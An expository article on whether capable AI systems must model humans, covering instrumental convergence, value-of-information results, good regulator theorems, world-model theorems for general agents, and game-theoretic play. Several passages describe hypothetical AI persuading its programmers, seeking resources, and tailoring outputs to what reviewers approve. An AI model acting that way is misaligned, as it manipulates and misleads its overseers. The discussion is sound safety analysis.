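# Whether any capable system acting in the world is driven to model humans

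## The claim that capable systems will model people

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has a human model when it holds information that lets it predict what people do, want or judge, whether or not anyone put that information there. Several AI safety researchers have argued that any sufficiently capable system acting in the world will end up with such a model, whatever its task. They reason that people shape almost every place where a system could operate, so a system that ignores them will predict and plan badly.

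The claim extends to tasks that do not look social. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies long-term risks from AI, gives the example of a toaster oven. A machine reading the printed directions would do better to work out what the writer meant than to treat them as a list of facts about knobs and temperatures, because directions leave things out. "Preheat for five minutes" does not mention shutting the door, but a reader who thinks about what the writer wanted will shut it anyway.

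Some safety proposals depend on a system that is very good at science or engineering but knows little about people, so it would be poor at manipulating them. If capable systems learn about people regardless of their task, those proposals need a way to prevent this, and doing so may make the systems much less capable.

### The argument in premises

The argument covers two kinds of system, predictors and planners. A predictor is trained to forecast data, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the next word of a sentence. A planner chooses actions for their consequences. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a page from an online reference work on AI safety to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, describes planning as modelling the probability $P(Y|X)$ of an outcome $Y$ given an action $X$, then picking an $X$ that makes $Y$ likely. Either kind of system may contain a world model, which is information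 about how its environment changes, including in response to its own actions.

1. In almost every real environment, the outcomes that a system has to predict or bring about depend partly on what people do, want or believe.
2. To predict or plan well, a system needs information about whatever influences those outcomes.
3. Training that rewards good prediction or planning finds such information and keeps it.
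4. A capable predictor or planner will therefore contain a human model, whatever its task.

Formal tasks are the obvious exception to the premise about people's influence. Their rules and test of success are fully written down, so a machine can check them. Examples include chess and proving a theorem in a language that a proof-checking program can read. Outside events don't change which chess moves are legal. But whether a task is an exception depends on how it is defined. Arbital treats tic-tac-toe as a closed problem that a computer can explore completely, but adds that playing against a human is different, since someone could bribe or distract the player.

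The premise that a system needs information about every influence is too strong, and an exact result addresses this. It uses the value of information, which is how much better a planner can do if it learns a fact before it acts. Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two streets. The high street takes 10 minutes on an ordinary day and 30 when stallholders hold a market there, which they do on half of all days. The back street always takes 15. A robot that cannot tell which days are market days should always use the back street, since the high street averages 20. A robot that knows the stallholders' plans can use the high street on free days and the back street on market days, for an average of 12.5 minutes. The value of knowing the plans is therefore the 2.5 minutes saved per trip. If the robot already has a live camera showing whether stalls block the high street, that value falls to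 zero, because knowing the plans would not improve its choice.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, worked out in general when this happens. They draw a decision problem as a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a node for the decision $D$ and one or more nodes for utility, the payoff that the system is trying to maximise. Take any fact $X$ that the decision does not itself affect, and add it to what the system observes. The fact can have positive value only if

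$$X \not\perp U^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

where $U^D$ is the utility downstream of the decision and $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ is everything the system observes. In words, the diagram must still connect $X$ to the payoff once one holds fixed the decision and all the system's other observations. They also proved the converse: wherever the diagram leaves such a connection open, some choice of probabilities and payoffs that fits the diagram makes $X$ worth knowing. A forecast counts as a decision here, so the result covers predictors too.

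One example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. In the imagined cohort, the school a student attended affects the quality of their education, which in turn affects their grade. Gender affects neither, so only the school is useful for predicting the grade.

The premise survives in a trimmed form. Information about people is worth having when it bears on the outcome and the system's other observations do not already supply it. How often that holds is an empirical matter, and the theorem, which covers one decision at a time, does not settle it. (Other theorems show that agents competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, which leaves open whether people have to be in it.)

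The premise about training is empirical as well. Training can only find what the data contain, and it does not favor details that improve accuracy too little to justify the memory and computing time they use. A planner, however, can also act to gather information. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I (2019)* gives the example of an agent learning the Atari game Pong. Because its goal is to win, the agent has an incentive to send the ball where its opponent cannot reach, and therefore to learn where those regions are, even without being told to study the opponent.

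For planners, this leads to the stronger claim that human models are instrumentally convergent, meaning that they are useful for almost any goal and so should be expected in capable agents with very different goals. A short 2016 summary of instrumental convergence on the economics site Econlib describes an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such a machine would seek better technology and control of resources, and would try to persuade its programmers of things. Persuasion requires a model of humans. The other aims require one less directly, because most resources already belong to someone. Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness* places the turning point where a planner understands that it is an AI running on a computer in a complicated world, among programmers whose behaviour it can model.

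### How much of a person the model contains

"The system models people" can mean at least three things, and evidence for the mildest of them does little for the others.

The mildest version of the claim is that some information about people leaks into the system. Everitt and colleagues show how easily this can happen with an imagined university where a student's race affects which school the student attended. The predictor is not given race, but the best predictions use the school, so they can change when race changes. This dependence disappears only if the university withholds the school too. The school is a proxy, a variable that carries information about another variable that someone has removed or hidden. Such leakage is hard to rule out for any system that learns from records of human life. It is also a thin sort of modelling, since the predictor in the example doesn't need to represent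 race, or a student, as such.

A stronger claim is that the system can predict what people do. It might do this with a behavioural model, which predicts actions without representing the beliefs or aims behind them. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents (2017)*, a survey of methods for predicting what another artificial agent will do, lists conditional action frequencies among the simplest. A program using this method counts how often the other agent took each action in each situation and predicts that those frequencies will continue. A table of how many drivers turn left at a junction at each hour of the day is a behavioural model, and it may be enough for timing the traffic lights.

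The strongest claim is that the system models minds in detail, which takes a psychological model that represents beliefs, aims or ways of reasoning. The survey also covers such methods, including plan recognition, which infers what an agent is trying to do from its steps so far, and recursive reasoning, in which one agent considers what the other expects of it. Counting past behaviour works while situations repeat, but it fails on toaster directions the system has never seen, where knowing the writer's purpose still helps. Training would probably favour psychological models where people keep meeting new situations and the system has to keep up with them, and simpler models elsewhere.

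Within psychological modelling, Arbital further distinguishes between modelling other agents in general and modelling human beings realistically. A system could learn that opponents have aims and can fall for a bluff without learning anything about what frightens or flatters people.

How far a system goes along this range presumably depends on how much accuracy about people is useful for its task. Arbital's *Mindcrime* compares models of an aeroplane. A rough model needs only the plane's shape, mass and engine power, while one accurate enough for engineers has to include the airflow over the wings and the forces on the fan blades. More accuracy takes more detail, which is unnecessary for some questions, such as whether the plane will fit in a hangar.

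### Three routes by which people enter a problem

A system's environment can include people, such as pedestrians, customers, opponents and colleagues. Their actions change what happens next, so the system has to anticipate them as it would the weather.

People can also make the data that a system predicts. Someone wrote the text, chose which patients to scan, or decided where to put the thermometer. The system's predictions are of these records, which reflect the habits of whoever kept them, even when the subject is clouds or molecules.

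Finally, people choose the goal of the task, write the test and judge the result. A system whose training rewards high scores can use any information about how they judge, which may differ from information about how to do the job well.

A self-driving car meets people mainly through its environment, a language model mainly through its data, and a system taking an automatically scored test mainly through the people who wrote the test. A formal task can close some of these routes but not all of them. Fixed rules remove people from the environment, except as opponents. Self-play, in which a system learns by playing against or alongside copies of itself, removes human records from the data. Somebody still chose the task and wrote the test, and the hard question is whether the system has anything worth learning about them.

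### How the argument developed

The argument first appeared in a 2008 blog post by Yudkowsky. He thought that an AI told to model the world around it would look for highly accurate models of the people there, covering why they do, say, want and think what they do. He worried that the most accurate model of a person might itself be a person, so he wanted what he called nonperson predicates, tests that could establish that a given computation is definitely not a person. He compared the search for accurate models to astronomy, where early models of the planets used cycles upon cycles and did not much resemble the solar system. Later models followed each planet moment by moment under gravity, and were so exact that astronomers could deduce Neptune from unexplained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

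The post is mostly about whether such a model would be conscious, and very little of it addresses whether the AI would build one. The analogy with astronomy doesn't show that it would, because astronomers wanted to know the planets' positions as exactly as possible, while a system that delivers parcels has no comparable need to know about its customers.

Yudkowsky's pages on Arbital, which date from 2015, come closer to supplying it. They describe an instrumental pressure to model people, because a planner does better if it can predict them closely, work out what they would do if it acted differently, and search for events that would lead them to a particular result. The toaster oven example comes from these pages and shows how mundane the occasion can be. Yudkowsky was still mainly concerned with models that might be people, which he discussed as "mindcrime", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's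 word for moral harm inside a computation. But he no longer assumed that the pressure must end in an exact simulation. An efficient model might work with a range of possibilities about someone without ever running one complete person. A companion page, Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, describes an AI limited to coarse models of minds and notes that its designers would have to catch it modelling anything "partially affected by humans", which turns the premise about people's influence into an engineering problem.

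*Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019), was the first full discussion of whether to build systems that model people. Kumar worked at the AI company DeepMind and Garrabrant at MIRI. They used "human models" more narrowly than the definition above, mainly for models that a system learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences or approval, but also for models that imitate human thinking. They asked for more research on systems that don't use such models.

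Their main example is an AI that designs the mass transit system for a new city. Its builders test it first on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and the designs look good and come with supporting arguments and metrics. If the system produced those designs without modelling people, their looking good is decent evidence that they are good. If it did model people, it may have fitted the designs partly to what its reviewers approve of, which makes their approval weaker evidence. The example involves all three routes, since passengers are part of the environment, people compile the city data, and people judge the result.

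Kumar and Garrabrant accepted much of the case that human models are hard to avoid. The task of designing a transit system, for example, is hard even to specify without modelling the people it serves. They wrote that agents operating directly in the real world are likely to need human modelling, and that even abstract puzzles contain traces of their designers. Copying some human ways of thinking may also improve a system's performance, but it may bring in information about human preferences that is hard to separate out. However, they judged an AI trained in a virtual environment generated by a program to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

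Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied with an argument based on information. Each bit of information about the desired behaviour halves the set of possible behaviours, so twenty bits pick out one possibility in about a million. The behaviour people want from a capable assistant is one among vastly more possibilities than that, so specifying it takes many more bits. A general instruction to prefer low-impact plans supplies only a few. The most useful systems will be the ones that take in the most bits and interpret them correctly, and such a system understands people very well, whether or not its human model is explicit. Shah concluded that there would be a limit to how useful a system without a human model could be.

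This is a good argument about useful systems, but it doesn't extend to all capable ones. A paperclip-making machine could be extremely capable with almost no information about what anyone wants from it. The argument is weakest where the wanted behaviour is easy to write down. The rules of Go fit on a page, and they include a scoring rule that gives a program all the information it needs about what its makers want, without their reasons for wanting it. The argument looks much stronger for loosely specified work, such as running an office or designing a transit system.

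Shah, by then at DeepMind, and Garrabrant took up the disagreement in a recorded conversation in February 2021. Shah proposed rating how much a system models humans on a scale from 0 to 10. He claimed that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on what its builders want it to do, and less on where its training feedback comes from. In his view, a physics system that learns from human feedback would still be mostly about physics. He allowed that there is always some incentive to model people, on a broad enough definition of "incentive", because a system needs some information about people's preferences to do anything that they like.

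Garrabrant's questions brought out a difference between rewarding results and rewarding process. Trainers who reward only results, such as whether a calculation came out right, can keep the feedback fairly independent of themselves. Trainers who also judge the system's steps draw on their own sense of good reasoning. Unless there is a standard for good steps that is independent of humans, that feedback contains a lot of information about the trainers, and the system will pick it up. Shah accepted this and said he had not appreciated it when the conversation began. He guessed that feedback on process might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, though he said he had made the number up. For a system that does sales or marketing, he guessed an increase of one per cent, since the task is already about people. A tenfold increase is a large concession from someone who holds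 that the task matters most, although the total may still be small if the physics system had very little human information to begin with.

The two also had trouble saying what counts as modelling. Garrabrant had talked about mutual information between a system's contents and what people do, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Donald Hobson, who was in the audience, thought this set the bar too low and suggested counting only the information that remains after allowing for physics and other background facts. Garrabrant agreed that he had not meant mutual information as the test, and suspected that nobody had yet invented the right concept. Plain mutual information corresponds to the leakage claim, which nearly any system would satisfy.

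Shah was confident that strong scientific systems with little human modelling are possible, and gave AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an existing example. He was more doubtful about general scientific reasoning. A system could perhaps use something like evolution to discover how to reason, but he thought learning it from people was so much easier that builders would usually choose that. This prediction about builders' choices would hold even if no law of intelligence required human models.

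His other argument concerned systems far beyond human ability. A system that has learned only science but has goals may want more resources, since resources help with most goals. That gives it a reason to learn about the world outside its task, including the people in it. Such a system might start out ignorant of people and learn about them quickly. Shah mostly accepted that a somewhat superhuman science system would lack this knowledge, but thought the ignorance would not last as capability kept increasing. Garrabrant did not dispute this, and said he would not want to rely on such systems forever.

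High ability is not enough for the argument to hold. The system must plan toward goals that extend beyond its immediate problem, which Shah called something to worry about but perhaps not to assume. It also needs information about people and a way to act on it. If it cannot act on facts about people, they fail Everitt and colleagues' test, because the system cannot use them to get a better outcome. A Go program that scores only its board position and can only place stones has no use for resources, however well it plays.

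## What has been proved about agents and their models of the world

Several theorems connect success in an environment with having a model of it. None is specifically about people, but a person who affects the outcome is part of the environment, so a proof that every capable agent models its environment would seem to cover people too. Whether it does depends on what counts as a model and on how many different tasks the agent must do well.

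A robot courier can serve as a running example. The short route to its customer crosses a bridge that a keeper raises for boats, and another route avoids the bridge. The theorems differ a good deal in how much they imply the courier has to know about the keeper.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that whatever controls a system well must contain a model of it, whether or not anyone set out to build one. They hoped the result would lead to, among other things, a theory of what any brain must do to keep its owner alive.

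Their regulator responds to a system that outside disturbances keep pushing about. One of their examples is a hunter firing at a pheasant. The wind and the angle of the bird's flight are disturbances, the bird and the gun make up the system, and the hunter's brain is the regulator. The state of the system $S$ and the regulator's response $R$ together determine an outcome $Z$. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible:

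$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k)$$

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is zero when the same thing happens every time.

The proof supposes that, in a given state of the system, the regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another, with different outcomes. Shifting a little probability between the two responses, in whichever direction makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven, would lower the entropy, so this regulator was not the best possible. In a best possible regulator, all the responses that occur in a given state therefore lead to the same outcome, and the regulator can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome. This leaves a rule $h: S \to R$ that gives one response for each state, and Conant and Ashby count any regulator with such a rule as a model of the system.

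By that standard, a courier that avoids the bridge every day is a model of the bridge keeper, because it follows a rule, even though the rule gives the same response whatever the keeper does. It is also a perfect regulator, because its journey time never varies. A courier that throws every parcel into the river is a perfect regulator too, since low entropy requires only that the outcome be steady, not that it be good. The "every" in the title is also too strong, since Conant and Ashby allowed that a regulator can be optimal without being a model if it is unnecessarily complicated.

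In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) also criticized the proof for letting the regulator see the system's state directly. Such a regulator has nothing to work out, and one that merely copied the state as its response would count as a model. Wentworth showed that the argument still works if the regulator sees only data from which it could infer the state. But the argument then shows that the simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it had first inferred the state and then chosen a response, though it might reach the same response by some other calculation.

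Wentworth's repair gives the regulator a memory. Information arrives in two rounds. After the first round, $X$, the regulator decides what to keep. The second round, $Y$, determines which problem it faces, and only then does it act. It stores as little as it can while still making the best choice every time.

If two first-round observations imply the same probabilities for the state of the system, they call for the same choices later, so a regulator that stores no more than it needs stores them identically. If they imply different probabilities and the range of possible problems is rich enough, at least one problem has a different best answer in the two cases, so the regulator has to store them differently. Its memory therefore corresponds exactly to $P(S \mid X)$, the probabilities of the system's states given what it observed, and deserves to be called a model.

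Suppose the courier hears the harbour news in the morning and gets its orders at noon. If the order is always the same delivery, the courier only has to remember which route to take. But if the order could be anything, such as meeting a boat, photographing the raised bridge or handing the keeper a parcel, it has to remember everything the news implies about the keeper's day. The repair depends heavily on that variety of orders. It also assumes perfect choices and no wasted memory, which can't be expected of any real system.

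Researchers in artificial life have built many simple machines that do their tasks with no apparent model, which seems to contradict the slogan. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) address this in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They define regulation as keeping the agent and its environment within a set of good states, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as sensor readings come in.

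This covers every good regulator, including the simple machines, but the beliefs may be trivial, and a different observer could attribute different ones to the same machine. An office thermostat regulates the temperature even when people open windows and bring in laptops. An observer can interpret it as having beliefs about the temperature without attributing to it any beliefs about the people.

### Agents that can reach many goals

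A newer theorem assumes a much more competent agent and derives a much more definite model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, even if nobody built a model into it. The paper takes up an old dispute in AI, in which Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to the world without learning any explicit representation of it.

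They didn't accept a fixed rule as evidence of a world model, which they defined as an approximation $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ to the environment's transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$. Each probability is the chance that the environment moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$. Anyone who knows all of them can simulate the environment. This definition is stricter than common usage. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term surprisingly ambiguous and applies it to learned representations that capture only some aspects of an environment.

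The theorem's environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The agent sees the whole state, receives a goal, and chooses actions without randomising.

A goal consists of simple pieces, each requiring a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Pieces can follow one another in a fixed order, and the number of pieces in the longest sequence is the goal's depth $n$. A goal can also include alternatives, any one of which is enough. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to weigh the difficulty of the repair against its chance of finding the engineer.

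A failure rate $\delta$ sets how far the agent may fall short of perfection. For every goal of depth up to $n$, an agent with policy $\pi$ (its rule for choosing actions) must satisfy

$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi')$$

If the best possible agent achieves a goal half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.04$ must achieve it at least 48% of the time.

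The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices when it is given either-or goals. Suppose the keeper has the bridge up on any given visit with probability 0.3, and the courier is to visit ten times. The courier can succeed by finding the bridge up either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times, but it must commit to one alternative with its first action, say by turning left for "at most" and right for "more than". Nothing it does later changes the odds, so the best it can do is commit to the likelier alternative.

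With $k = 2$, the chance of "at most two" is 0.38, so the courier should turn right. With $k = 3$, the chance of "at most three" is 0.65, so it should turn left. As $k$ increases, the courier switches from right to left at the median number of raised bridges, here 3. Dividing this by the 10 visits gives 3/10 as an estimate of how often the keeper raises the bridge. We can make this estimate just by watching which way the courier turns, without looking inside it or asking it for a probability.

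An imperfect courier may switch in the wrong place. If it turned left at $k = 2$, it would have 62% of the best possible chance of success. A courier with $\delta = 0.04$ cannot make that mistake, but one with $\delta = 0.4$ can, and the estimate would then be 0.2. More visits make the estimate more accurate but also make the goal deeper. Ten visits require a depth of 21, because each visit adds two pieces to the sequence and the first action adds one.

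In general, if the true probability of a transition is $P$, the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The bound tightens when the agent fails less often or handles deeper goals. Depth can make up for frequent failure, because for any fixed $\delta$ below 1 the bound shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error falls faster than this bound, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$. The agent doesn't have to be good at every goal, since the proof uses only a small family of either-or goals like the courier's.

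Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount, and then gave them goals of depth 10 to 600. At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Increasing the depth to 600 barely reduced these errors, to 0.155 and 0.031, presumably because most of the remaining error came from what the agents had not learned about the environment.

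Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about $\delta$, but the average error still fell at about the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging for the method, because real agents will also fail completely at some goals. The result is not evidence that training creates world models, because Richens and colleagues built these agents with an explicit world model and tested whether someone who saw only their choices could recover it.

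The theorem needs goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent cares only about what happens immediately after its next action, its choices cannot be used to narrow down any transition probability, even if the agent is perfect. Such an agent has to know which action is best for each goal, but not how likely the action is to work. Its choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions have identical effects, and any given transition in that world could have any probability from 0 to 1.

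Short-sighted systems can still need information about people. Suppose a shop's program suggests one product and counts only whether the customer buys it on the spot. It needs information about which products sell better in which conditions, such as umbrellas outselling sun cream in the rain, but not about the share of customers who will buy an umbrella. Even this limited information is a thin behavioural model of the customers.

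### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments that they see only in part. An agent that may toss a coin can conceal what it knows. Offered two alternatives, it can pick each half the time, and with $\delta = 1/2$ that is always good enough. The extended theorem therefore needs $\delta < 1/2$, and its bound is looser. After $N$ visits, which take a depth of $2N+1$, the error is at most

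$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For a courier with $\delta = 0.04$ that makes 25 visits to a bridge that is up half the time, this comes to about 0.18, compared with about 0.10 in the original theorem. A randomising agent must still learn its environment, but its model of it can be less precise.

Cifuentes found that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. Each goal offers a choice between only two sequences. One might let the courier succeed either by finding the bridge up on its next visit or by finding it down on each of its next few visits. Suppose a perfect courier prefers the raised bridge to four lowered bridges in a row, but prefers three lowered bridges in a row to the raised bridge. Those two choices show that the keeper raises the bridge with a probability between about 0.28 and 0.32.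 With goals like these, the error falls as $\log n / n$, faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Under partial observation, Cifuentes's theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. An agent can therefore achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. On the goals in the proof, an agent can do no better than to choose its first action well and then move at random, and the first choice depends on knowing the true probabilities. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the theorem fails, since an agent to which all states look alike can then perform perfectly while knowing nothing about how they change. Cifuentes leaves open how much one could still recover in such cases, and adds that rewarding speed might also break the theorem, since moving at random is slow.

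The catch matters for psychological models because people's beliefs and intentions are hidden states. If a courier had to be good at goals such as "make the keeper expect a boat", Cifuentes's theorem implies that it would have to know how the keeper's expectations change. If its goals mention only whether the bridge goes up, the theorem gives no reason to think that it knows anything about her expectations. Most goals in training are probably like the bridge goal, since it is hard to score a system on something that nobody can observe.

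### What the bound implies about a person

The goals in the 2025 proof are navigation tasks for a lone agent. Richens and colleagues see this as a strength. Some theories trace abilities such as planning and imagination to life in complex social groups, and the theorem suggests that ordinary pursuit of goals could produce them instead. But because the theorem also holds in a world without people, it can establish that agents must model people only with the added premise that people are part of the environment and affect its transitions.

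If we accept that premise, we can calculate the bound. The table shows the error the original theorem allows an agent with $\delta = 0.04$ for human actions of three different probabilities.

| Probability of the person's action | Depth 50 | Depth 200 | Depth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.103 | 0.051 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

An agent that can handle goals of depth 50 must therefore know the probability of a human action with even odds to within about 0.10. For example, a courier that can handle such goals could not mistake a keeper who raises the bridge half the time for one who hardly ever does.

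Rare actions are different because the allowed error can exceed their probability. Suppose an inspector stops the courier on one trip in a hundred. At depth 50 the allowed error is about 0.02, so the courier could assume that inspections never happen and stay within it. Depth 50 gives the courier about 24 trips, and the chance of completing all 24 without an inspection is 79%. Given a choice between "no inspections" and "at least one", it will choose "no inspections" whether or not it knows about the inspector. The allowed error falls below the probability of an inspection only at a depth of about 208. Richens and colleagues concluded more generally that imperfect agents, or agents with limited goals, may need only a sparse world model that covers the more common transitions.

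Many important human actions are rare in this way, such as an operator shutting a machine down. The few tasks in which the rare action is itself the goal are an exception. A courier that had to be good at getting inspected, for example, would have to choose behaviour that makes an inspection nearly as likely as possible, so it would need to know what attracts inspectors.

Competence over such a wide range of goals may be too much to assume. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no agent is likely to be competent everywhere in a world much larger than itself. A realistic general agent is good at some goals in some places, and needs to learn only the transitions that matter for those goals. Whether its model includes a given person then depends on whether that person affects any of those transitions.

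The theorem's other assumptions suit machines and mazes better than people. Transition probabilities must stay fixed, but a bridge keeper gains experience, gets tired and eventually retires. Treating her experience and mood as part of the state keeps the probabilities fixed, but it creates vastly more states, most of which the courier cannot see. The agent must also be able to return to every state, because the proof puts it in the same situation repeatedly. Once the courier has tricked a keeper, the keeper is unlikely to return to her earlier state.

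Where the theorem does apply, it yields a table of the chance of each thing the keeper might do in each situation, which is a behavioural model. The proof does not require the agent to represent why she does it, or to represent her as a person at all. An entry such as "the bridge goes up three times in ten" is enough. Richens and colleagues also point out that the theorem shows only that the information is present in the agent's policy, not that the agent plans with it.

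The table may also leave out causes. If a boat always sounds its horn in the same time step as the keeper raises the bridge, the transition probabilities may not show whether the keeper is responding to the boat or the boat to the keeper. According to Richens and colleagues, an agent can be competent at every goal in one environment without knowing these causes, but an agent that adapts to enough changes in the environment must know them. Richens and Everitt proved the second point in 2024. It is arguably the more relevant result for modelling people, who often change their habits, but it applies only to agents that cope with a large range of such changes.

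### One task instead of many

Most systems today perform a narrower range of tasks than these theorems assume, and many perform only one. For a single task, the right test is the value of information. Everitt and colleagues' 2021 condition determines whether knowing about the keeper could help the courier at all, and simple arithmetic shows how much it would help.

Suppose the short route takes 10 minutes when the bridge is down and 40 when the keeper has raised it, which happens with probability 0.3. The other route always takes 20. A courier that cannot predict the keeper should use the short route, which takes $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 40 = 19$ minutes on average. A courier that can predict her switches to the other route whenever the bridge will be up, which reduces the average to $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 20 = 13$ minutes. Predicting the keeper therefore saves an average of 6 minutes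 a trip.

Now suppose the other route takes 8 minutes. The courier should use it every time, and predicting the keeper is worth nothing. She raises the bridge as often as before, and her habits are just as easy to learn. Only the road has changed. For another route that takes $T$ minutes, with $T$ between 10 and 40, the value of a perfect prediction is

$$\min(19,\, T) - (7 + 0.3\,T)$$

This is zero at both ends of the range and highest, at 6.3 minutes, when $T = 19$ and the two routes are equally good on average. Predicting a person helps most when the system faces a close decision that depends on her. Knowing how much a person does is therefore not enough to tell whether a system has reason to model her.

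A valuable prediction need not come from insight into the keeper. Suppose the harbour publishes a timetable that is right nine times in ten, both when the bridge is up and when it is down. A courier that follows it averages 14.3 minutes a trip, saving 4.7 of the 6 minutes that perfect prediction would save. A perfect model of the keeper's mind could therefore save at most another 1.3 minutes, which may be too small a gain for training to produce one.

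The timetable stops being useful on the day of a regatta, or when a new keeper starts with different habits. It then helps to know that the keeper is trying to let boats through without holding up the road for long. This knowledge helps more if the courier can radio ahead and ask her to wait, because her response depends partly on what the courier says, and the timetable doesn't show how she answers requests. Everitt and colleagues' test applies only to facts that the decision does not change, so it does not cover this case.

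Widening the courier's job restores the conditions of the general theorems. The keeper's habits don't matter when there is one customer and an 8-minute alternative, but with customers all over town, whether to take the bridge will be a close decision for some deliveries, and knowing her habits will help the courier choose. If the orders can also concern the bridge itself, the courier needs something like the full set of probabilities that Richens and colleagues recover.

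So excelling at one task, even an impressive one, is weak evidence that a system models people. A poker program can follow an equilibrium strategy, which guards against every opponent without modeling any of them. A program confined to formal mathematics may do best with a simple model of its task that leaves people out. A general assistant, by contrast, has to handle thousands of kinds of request, many with several steps, and people affect the outcome of most of them.

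## Chess, Go and poker: beating people without studying them

Predicting people helps a chess program play against them, because the opponent chooses half the moves. But programs overtook the best human players largely without doing so. This was possible because of a theorem about games in which one side's gain is the other side's loss.

### The minimax guarantee

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player wins exactly what the other loses. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has a value $v$:

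$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two players' strategies, which may involve chance, and $u(x,y)$ is what the first player wins on average. The left-hand side is the most the first player can average against an opponent who always finds the most damaging reply. A player whose strategy reaches that maximum averages at least $v$ against any opponent, which is called the minimax guarantee. If the rules favor neither side, or the players alternate sides, $v$ is zero and such a player cannot lose on average. When both players use such strategies, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither could gain by switching alone.

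In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time wins, draws and loses equally often whether the opponent plays rock, paper or scissors. If a win scores one point and a loss minus one, the player's average score is therefore zero against any opponent, including one who knows the strategy.

Now suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$ a round. Choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability still gains nothing on average. Modelling this opponent therefore helps a player come out ahead, but it isn't needed to break even.

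Always playing paper is also risky, because an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round. One such round cancels the average gain from four earlier ones, so playing paper loses on average if there is more than a one in five chance that the opponent has already switched. The opponent's habit also takes time to detect. Even in a game with only three moves, someone playing paper would need about 44 rounds before an average gain of 0.25 was two standard errors above zero.

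Exploiting opponents is far harder in poker, as Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019). The methods then available needed too many hands to compete with human ability except in small games. Every superhuman program the paper lists, for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker, came from trying to approximate an equilibrium rather than from looking for the opponent's weaknesses.

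Rock-paper-scissors is unusual because choosing each move with equal probability only breaks even on average, however badly the opponent plays. In richer games, an equilibrium strategy can profit from an opponent's mistakes without predicting them. A chess program takes an undefended queen whether or not it had predicted the blunder.

The guarantee is only about not losing, though, so a program scored on how much it wins from weak players would still have a reason to study them.

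### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Chess programs beat world champions before they could learn the game for themselves. IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, and for two decades afterwards the strongest engines relied on human chess knowledge that programmers had written into them. For Go, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist found successful rules of thumb, so a program had to learn what makes a good position.

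DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from databases of human games, so people were a source of its training data as well as its opponents. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules and learned entirely by playing against itself, without human games. AlphaZero then applied this approach to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), using one architecture for all three.

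AlphaZero began with an untrained neural network, so its first moves were close to random. Before each move it searched ahead, using the network to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. After each batch of games, training adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search preferred and the results of the games. The improved network made later searches stronger, which produced better games to learn from.

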